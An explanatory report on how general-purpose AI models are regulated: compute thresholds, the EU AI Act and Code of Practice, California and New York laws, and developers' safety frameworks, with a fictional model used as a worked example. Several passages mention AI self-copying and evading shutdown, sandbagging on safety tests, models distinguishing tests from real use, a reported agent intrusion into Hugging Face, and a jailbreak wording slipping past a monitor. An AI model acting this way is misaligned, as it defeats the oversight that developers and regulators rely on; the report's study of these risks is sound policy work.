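# How general-purpose AI is regulated for safety, and how developers' commitments relate to the law

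## What is a general-purpose AI model, and why regulate it separately?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2023, when no statute dealt specifically with such models, the companies that train them began to make joint public promises about safety. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws aimed at the models themselves. Some of what those laws require, such as writing and publishing a plan for handling severe risks, began as a promise, so regulation in this field combines public law with rules that companies wrote for themselves.

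### The model, the product and the companies around them

A general-purpose AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which set how strongly the parts of a neural network act on one another. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers as the model processes enormous quantities of text, images or audio. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of work. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason the most demanding rules apply to only a few companies.

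Hardly anyone uses a model such as GPT-5 on its own. People usually use it through a product such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. EU law calls this kind of product an "AI system".

Suppose a software firm builds a customer-service chatbot on a model from OpenAI, and an airline puts the chatbot on its website. OpenAI is the developer, the company that trains and releases the model. The airline is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, uses "provider" for the developer and "downstream provider" for the software firm. A single company can fill more than one role, as OpenAI does when it sells ChatGPT. Adjusting another company's model does not usually make a firm a developer. According to the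 European Commission's *General FAQ*, it does so only when the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

"General-purpose" is harder to define, because the Act requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks but gives no test for either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The rule has exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if training it took 10²⁴ operations, because it can do only one narrow task.

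### Why rules for particular uses are not enough

Governments already regulate much of AI through its uses. A medical regulator can check a diagnostic tool, and employment law applies to software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act started out this way too. According to *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, the original design put responsibility on the providers of AI systems, judged in context, and lawmakers added a parallel regime for models only when ChatGPT and similar tools appeared during the negotiations. Rules about use make sense because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, but some risks arise before anyone has chosen a use, or outside the uses a law lists.

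A person with little scientific training might misuse a chatbot by asking it for help in making a biological weapon. The rules for medicine and hiring would not apply, because no hospital or employer is involved. Criminal law can punish the person afterwards, but the developer is the one in a position to test the model for this ability beforehand. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop such weapons.

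An accident can also start in the model. Suppose programmers at banks, hospitals and power companies all rely on a model that tends to leave the same security hole in the code it writes. Each industry's regulator would see the failures in its own industry, but none would have authority over the model that caused them. Current systems are known to write flawed code and fabricate information. These faults matter more in AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and give people less chance to step in.

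Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For example, an agent doing research inside its developer's company might copy itself to outside computers and evade attempts to shut it down. There may then be no product, customer or deployer, so a rule about uses may have nothing to apply to. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, though models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. They made that judgement before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in 2026.

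Rules about use are still needed, because a deployer knows things that a developer cannot, such as who the patients or job applicants are. The case for regulating models separately is that somebody has to look for dangers in a model before thousands of products are built on it, and the developer is best placed to do that.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

The main laws on AI models so far rely on training compute to determine which models they cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The count does not measure how fast the computers work.

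The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the same figure until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers whose models exceed the EU or California threshold take on extra duties.

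For a common type of language model, the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

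Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's, so the model would fall under the stricter European duties but would not meet the Californian definition. These numbers are realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3, which is over both thresholds.

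A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. With the figures the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), the model in the example needs about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for twelve weeks.

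Which computation to count is partly a matter of choice. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission wants developers to count the cumulative total, including fine-tuning and the computation spent on generating private training data, even if they discard that data. It excludes failed experiments and the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* for counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. That argument is weaker now, because Bengio and colleagues found that by early 2026 improvements were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

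The same shift exposes the main weakness of compute thresholds, which is that compute is a poor proxy for danger. A model can become more capable after training if its operator lets it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more computation when it runs. The second model would fall well below the EU's threshold. Distillation has a similar effect, as do better algorithms, which each year reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

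Defenders of thresholds concede much of this, but reply that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and certainly before release, whereas test results and user numbers come later. Heim and Koessler add that compute is inexpensive to calculate, that a cloud company can verify it without learning trade secrets, and that it rises with cost, so small firms mostly fall below the thresholds. They would use it only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look, and would choose safeguards based on tests of what a model can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise attributes the reliance on thresholds to how easily they identify models of concern in advance, if imperfectly.

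The reply works well for a harmless model that crosses the compute threshold, since the only result is that its developer does some unnecessary testing. It works much less well for a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, because that model may go unexamined. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model as carrying systemic risk whatever its compute. Researchers still disagree about thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some favour well-made thresholds, some oppose any, and others would accept them only in combination with closer measures of risk.

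More efficient training is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. Epoch AI's list, compiled up to about mid-2025, had 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular reviews. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its figure and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed American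 threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers. Leading models were by then at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

### Who decides how to control the risk

Once a law has defined which models it covers, it must set out what their developers have to do. One option is to prescribe specific controls, as a building code does when it requires fire doors. An AI law of this type might list the tests that every developer must run and the security measures that must protect the model's weights. Inspectors can easily check compliance, but legislators have to know which controls work, and with frontier models the methods change faster than statutes do.

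A law can instead set the required result and let the firm decide how to achieve it, as a limit on a factory's emissions does. An equivalent rule for general-purpose AI would be that no model may give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. Enforcing that rule requires a way to measure the result. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world. Waiting to see what happens after release is not acceptable when the result could be a catastrophe.

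Management-based regulation requires a firm to write its own plan for controlling a risk and then follow it. Food-safety law, for example, often requires a processor to work out where contamination could enter its production line and write down how it will prevent it. The approach suits risks that the firm understands better than the regulator does. That describes frontier AI fairly well, because outsiders know little about how companies build, test and safeguard their most advanced models. The approach was also practical for legislators because the plans already existed. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, documents that set out how a developer will manage severe risks as its models improve. The drawback is that a firm can write an undemanding plan, or revise its plan when it becomes inconvenient.

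### Promises, codes and statutes

How much such a plan binds a company depends on the legal status of the duty behind it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute required when the developer made it. The developer can usually withdraw or rewrite it, though doing so does some harm to its reputation and perhaps carries some risk under consumer-protection law if the promise misled people.

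A statute binds a developer whether it agrees or not, and a regulator or court can impose penalties. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign it. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that does not sign must show compliance by what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means", and must persuade the Commission that those means are adequate.

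Companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. In 2025 the Code made these frameworks a way of showing compliance, and from January 2026 California required large frontier developers to publish them.

The table gives the main dates. The EU dates come from the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), except for the date when the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these developers) first used its new powers. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler.

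| Date | Event | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make safety commitments at the White House | Voluntary commitment |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties above 10²⁶ operations | Executive order, revoked January 2025 |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks | Voluntary commitment |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Statute |
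| 10 July 2025 | Independent experts deliver the Code of Practice to the Commission | Code that helps show compliance |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply | Statute |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Statute |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models | Statute |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends developers its first formal requests for information | Enforcement of a statute |
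| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Statute |

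## What have developers promised, and how does a safety framework work?

Developers have made two main sets of safety promises to governments, one at the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The White House promises are a list of good practices. In Seoul, companies made the harder promise to decide in advance how much risk would be too much and to publish a plan for staying below that level.

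### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list eight more signatories from that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

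1. Have staff and outside experts "red-team" new models, which means attacking them to find dangers such as help with weapons, hacking or self-copying.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against theft.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images.
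6. Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises took effect immediately, but none set a deadline for showing results. The red-teaming promise lists the dangers to look for but doesn't specify a number of tests or a result that would stop a release. A company could discover that its model helped with weapons, publish the finding and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any of the eight promises.

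The scope was also odd. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any already on the market, including GPT-4. On a literal reading, a company that only caught up with GPT-4 had promised no red-teaming. In September the White House changed the comparison to each signatory's own best model. Wang and colleagues make two further criticisms. The same text went to companies in very different businesses, so some that mostly did not develop models promised to protect model weights. Also, nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises.

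### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Besides North American companies, the signatories included organisations from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

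This time the commitments set a deadline, requiring each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached or exceeded them. In the strongest clause, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring its risk below the threshold.

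The clause covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But each company sets its own threshold, and one that sets it high enough will never have to stop. A threshold may describe a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Governments have input on the thresholds only "as appropriate". The text does not define "severe", and each company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Companies may also change their approach later if they publish the change and their reasons.

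*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories.

### The parts of a framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient example because it is fairly short and keeps its steps separate. The April 2025 version still applied in early 2026, before OpenAI rewrote its safety rules later that year.

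The framework deals only with severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. (California's SB 53 sets a much lower bar, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.) OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is also plausible and measurable. The risk must be new, meaning that people could not have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to repair. Three kinds of capability met these criteria, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

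| Capability | High | Critical | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes a bottleneck, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
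| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Security controls |

At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. This promise is close to the strongest clause in the Seoul commitments. But the framework does not yet include that standard, and OpenAI would write it, so the company has a good deal of control over when the halt ends.

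The criteria for including a risk in the framework matter as much as the thresholds. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now deals with political manipulation mainly through its usage rules. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. The requirement that a risk be measurable is more worrying, because it gives less protection against dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI puts several of these on a second list for research, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

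### One model, from test result to release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model called Heron (the model and its scores are fictional). Staff begin with automated biology tests. They use a version of Heron that almost never refuses, because a refusal would not show whether the model could answer, and they give it the best software tools available. The questions cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, including how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong.

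OpenAI decided beforehand that a score of 70% would be a warning sign, and Heron scores 78%. A written test only approximates the help a person would get in practice, so the score alone does not establish that Heron has crossed the threshold. Staff include the score in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The committee can decide that Heron has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more evidence. It asks for a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with Heron and some without. Those with Heron do far better, and the committee concludes that Heron has reached the High threshold.

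OpenAI must now protect Heron's weights with security controls, including strict limits on which employees can access them. Before it releases Heron to the public, it must also show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safeguards Report describes three safeguards: Heron refuses dangerous requests, a second model monitors conversations for signs of weapons work, and OpenAI bans users who attempt such work. For each safeguard, staff choose how to measure whether it works and what score it must reach. The red team then finds a wording that gets past the refusals, and the second model catches only six in ten attempts that use it. The committee decides that this is not good enough and recommends that OpenAI offer Heron only to vetted laboratories until the monitoring improves.

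The recommendation is not binding. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the committee's members and can act without consulting them. The main check on the chief executive is the board of directors, which can reverse the decision. Its safety committee can review decisions and demand reports. So Heron can reach the public if the advisers are satisfied, or if the chief executive overrules them and the board does not step in.

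Outsiders have no vote on whether OpenAI releases a model. OpenAI's promise to bring in independent testers applies only if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. For major releases, it promises to publish its test results and the reasons for its decision, redacted where it thinks necessary. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisers' recommendation, but the framework does not oblige OpenAI to publish it, so the public might never learn of the disagreement over Heron.

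If another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements for Heron. It would first have to confirm the facts and judge that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Having to announce the change is a real restraint, but the comparison with the rival is a weak one, because almost any safeguard would be enough if the rival had none.

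OpenAI can also rewrite the framework. It reviews the document at least once a year, the advisory group comments on proposed changes, and the leadership decides whether to adopt them.

### How other companies' frameworks compare

The other four companies compared here all published new versions of their frameworks in 2026: Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in February, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) in June.

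Most developers track similar risks. Microsoft tracks weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Google DeepMind covers weapons, hacking, AI research and models that escape human control. It also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's thresholds are less specific than OpenAI's. Its weapons threshold refers to help that would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", without a figure. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier for harm that would be significant but not severe.

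Meta gives the most numbers. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking exercises in every category, with ten tries at each, Meta rates its hacking risk as moderate or lower. For a model whose biology risk is above moderate, Meta's example of an acceptable result is a safe answer or refusal to at least 80% of dangerous requests, and to at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round the safeguards. Numbers let outsiders judge how demanding a standard is. This one is not very demanding, because a model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the requests that use these tricks and still pass, although Meta may raise the figure where the risk is greater.

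The laws have started to shape these documents too. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from the end of December, divided risk into malicious use and loss of control, and xAI presented it as complying with California's law. Six months later, xAI was also drawing on the EU's Code of Practice. Meta now counts any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations as frontier AI, the same figure California uses.

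The frameworks offer weaker protection for internal use, meaning use by the developer's own staff, than for release. OpenAI requires safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, but has no matching rule for biology. Google DeepMind does not apply its misuse safeguards to internal use and relies instead on background checks and access limits for employees. Once a model reaches the relevant threshold, however, the company requires a risk assessment before "high-risk" internal use, such as letting the model automate AI research. Meta promises to assess catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and to give the authorities summaries "as appropriate".

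Outside testing is mostly optional. Google DeepMind involves external experts "as needed", and Meta uses them "where appropriate". Meta promises to describe in its published reports how much access outside evaluators had, so readers would at least be able to see when evaluators had little access. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the April update overall but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

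Companies differ most on pausing development. Google DeepMind does not explicitly promise to stop. It will release a model that has crossed a threshold only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk, but for misuse risks it does not require the safeguards needed for release while the model is still being developed. Meta's 2025 framework had the instruction "Stop" for a model at its critical threshold. The 2026 version replaced this with "Develop with Mitigations", which allows development to continue only with working safeguards, and Meta itself judges whether that condition is met. Meta calls the new version more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and in some other respects it is. A model now reaches the High threshold if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, where previously it had to "uniquely enable" one, and Meta has added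 loss of control to its list of risks.

The best comparison for Microsoft and xAI is a study of twelve companies' earlier frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The standard is severe for a young field, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

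Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies which measure risk against their competitors could lower their standards together. Google DeepMind's framework allows such comparisons. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, the company can count that as evidence that its own release adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not promise to announce when it has relied on such a comparison.

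### Why companies made these promises

Companies rarely explain their motives in full, so outsiders have to infer them from what the companies write and do. The most straightforward motive is concern about safety. A company with this motive should keep its promises even where outsiders can't check, such as in guarding model weights or limiting internal use. It should also want rules that bind its rivals. Google DeepMind argues that some protections help society only if every relevant company adopts them. That argument is reasonable, but it also means that a sincere company might drop a burdensome promise once it decides that the promise is pointless because its rivals haven't done the same.

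Reputation is another motive. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their standing affects hiring or relations with regulators. A company that cares mainly about its image should do better on promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a framework before a summit, than on those they can't. Wang and colleagues' results loosely fit this pattern, as the average score was 17% for the security of model weights and 53% for all the promises. But they counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company has good reasons not to publish details of its defences.

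Companies may also have hoped to shape the law. The White House called its commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The law firm DWT noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the government might use them as a framework for later action. A company with this aim would probably promise things that it already does or can easily do, keep those promises while legislators are watching, and support a law based on its own practice.

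A company that wants to delay regulation would sign much the same text, but as a substitute for a law. Wang and colleagues point out that a public pledge can create the impression of significant action when nothing has changed. If the company's aim is delay, we would expect it to oppose laws that would make its own promises enforceable, and to comply less when the threat of legislation fades. Its lobbying is therefore better evidence of this motive than its safety framework. Relaxing a safeguard after a rival's release is poor evidence of any motive, because a company could do that out of concern for safety, its image or its profits.

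## How does the EU AI Act bind developers of general-purpose models?

The EU's AI Act sets duties at two levels. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, respect copyright and describe its training data. A company whose model carries systemic risk must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act states these extra duties only in broad terms. Most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which takes much of its content from safety frameworks that companies had already written.

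The duties apply to any developer whose model is on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that builds its own model into a product for the EU market has put the model on the market too, so it can't avoid the duties by selling only the finished product. There is an exception for models without systemic risk that a company uses only for internal processes, if these processes are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights.

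### What every developer owes

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists four duties. One is to keep technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. An annex sets the minimum contents, including the model's architecture and size, the origin of its training data, the computation used and the energy consumed. The documentation is not public, but the developer must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, and they must keep any trade secrets in it confidential.

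Developers must provide a separate set of documents to downstream firms, which build products on their models. A software company that builds an airline's chatbot on an OpenAI model, for instance, needs to know what the model does badly before deciding what the chatbot should be allowed to do. OpenAI must give the company enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet the company's own duties under the Act, though OpenAI may protect its trade secrets.

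The developer also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved that right. A newspaper, for example, can reserve it with a machine-readable notice on its website. The policy must explain how the developer finds and obeys such notices, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary.

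Finally, the developer must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. In it, the developer lists the main types of source and the web domains that supplied the most material, but not individual works. A novelist could learn from the summary that a developer had scraped a certain website, but often not whether a particular book was in the data.

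Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that allows only research, or that requires very large users to negotiate separate terms, does not count as open-source. The exemption makes sense for documentation, since outsiders can examine an open-source model directly. It doesn't extend to the copyright policy or the training summary, because outsiders can learn little about a model's training data from its weights.

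Models with systemic risk get no exemption, whatever their licence. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has downloadable weights, but its estimated training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold, so Meta would have to meet the full set of duties.

Llama 3.1 also has a later deadline because Meta released it in 2024. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Companies replace their leading models within months, so by late 2026 most frontier models had come out after the cut-off and did not qualify for the delay.

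### How a model enters the stricter tier

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, has three parts. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the models.

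Under Article 51, a model enters the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies plan how much compute to use before a large training run, this duty often arises before the model exists.

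The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. To decide, it looks at other measures, such as the number of users, the quality of the training data and the model's benchmark performance. A developer can ask for a reassessment starting six months after the designation.

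Much of this depends on developers' honesty. A company that trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations but counted only 0.9 × 10²⁵ would stay out of the tier unless someone checked. Three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers raised this problem in an open letter, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their compute use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

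### What the stricter tier adds

Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and document attempts to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
3. track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
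4. protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The Act's wording leaves most of the hard questions open. It doesn't specify how many experts should spend how long trying to get weapons advice out of a model, or how much risk may remain after the developer has done its best. "Adequate" cybersecurity could mean protection against a dishonest employee or against a foreign intelligence service, which have very different costs. The Code of Practice is meant to give developers a way to find out whether they are complying, and to give the Commission something to measure them against.

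### The Code's safety chapter

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission and the EU governments' AI Board endorsed it in August 2025 as an adequate way to show compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The much longer chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter requires the kind of framework that companies promised in Seoul. The framework must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards a model needs at each tier and explain how the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

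A company must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. It can add others. The requirement to cover manipulation probably explains why OpenAI still has risk tiers for it, in a document separate from its Preparedness Framework.

By the time each model reaches the market, the developer must also send the AI Office a Model Report describing the model, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it has already sent an interim one and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith.

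These rules would have changed how OpenAI handled Heron, the fictional model that gave novices too much help with biology. Before training began, OpenAI would have had to notify the Commission that Heron was going to pass the compute threshold. It would have given the AI Office its unredacted framework. Once the tests showed a problem, OpenAI could have gone ahead with Heron only if it judged the risks acceptable by its own published criteria, with a margin for error. It would normally have needed independent evaluators too, unless Heron was similar to a model the company had already shown to be safe, or OpenAI had searched and found nobody qualified.

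If OpenAI's chief executive then overruled the safety advisers, the company would at least have to explain to a regulator, in its Model Report, how it reached the decision. The public would see less, because the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

OpenAI would not need the AI Office's permission to release Heron. The Code has no licensing stage, so a model can go on sale the day the Office receives its report. As with the Seoul commitments, the company writes the criteria by which it judges the risk. But here the regulator can read the criteria, ask the company to justify them and decide that they fall short of what Article 55 requires.

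Developers can rewrite their frameworks, and must review them at least once a year. They must give the AI Office each new version within five business days, with a changelog that records the version number, the date, what changed and why. A company can still lower its standards, but the changelog makes it difficult to do so quietly and records the company's reasons before any dispute begins.

### What counts as a serious incident

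Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* lists them:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
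- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "directly or indirectly" make the definition broad, because harm could count even if it came from a person acting on a model's bad advice. The definition is also narrow, because the harm must actually happen. A model that tries to copy itself to outside computers and fails has not caused a serious incident, although a safety regulator would probably want to know about it. The definition also refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 applies it to models. The Commission has done little to clear this up. Its draft guidance on incident reporting (European Commission, 2025) quoted the definition but left out the duty on models with systemic risk.

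The Code fills part of the gap. It adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, including when someone steals a model's weights or a model copies its own weights out. It also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines that start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
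| Serious cybersecurity breach, including loss of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

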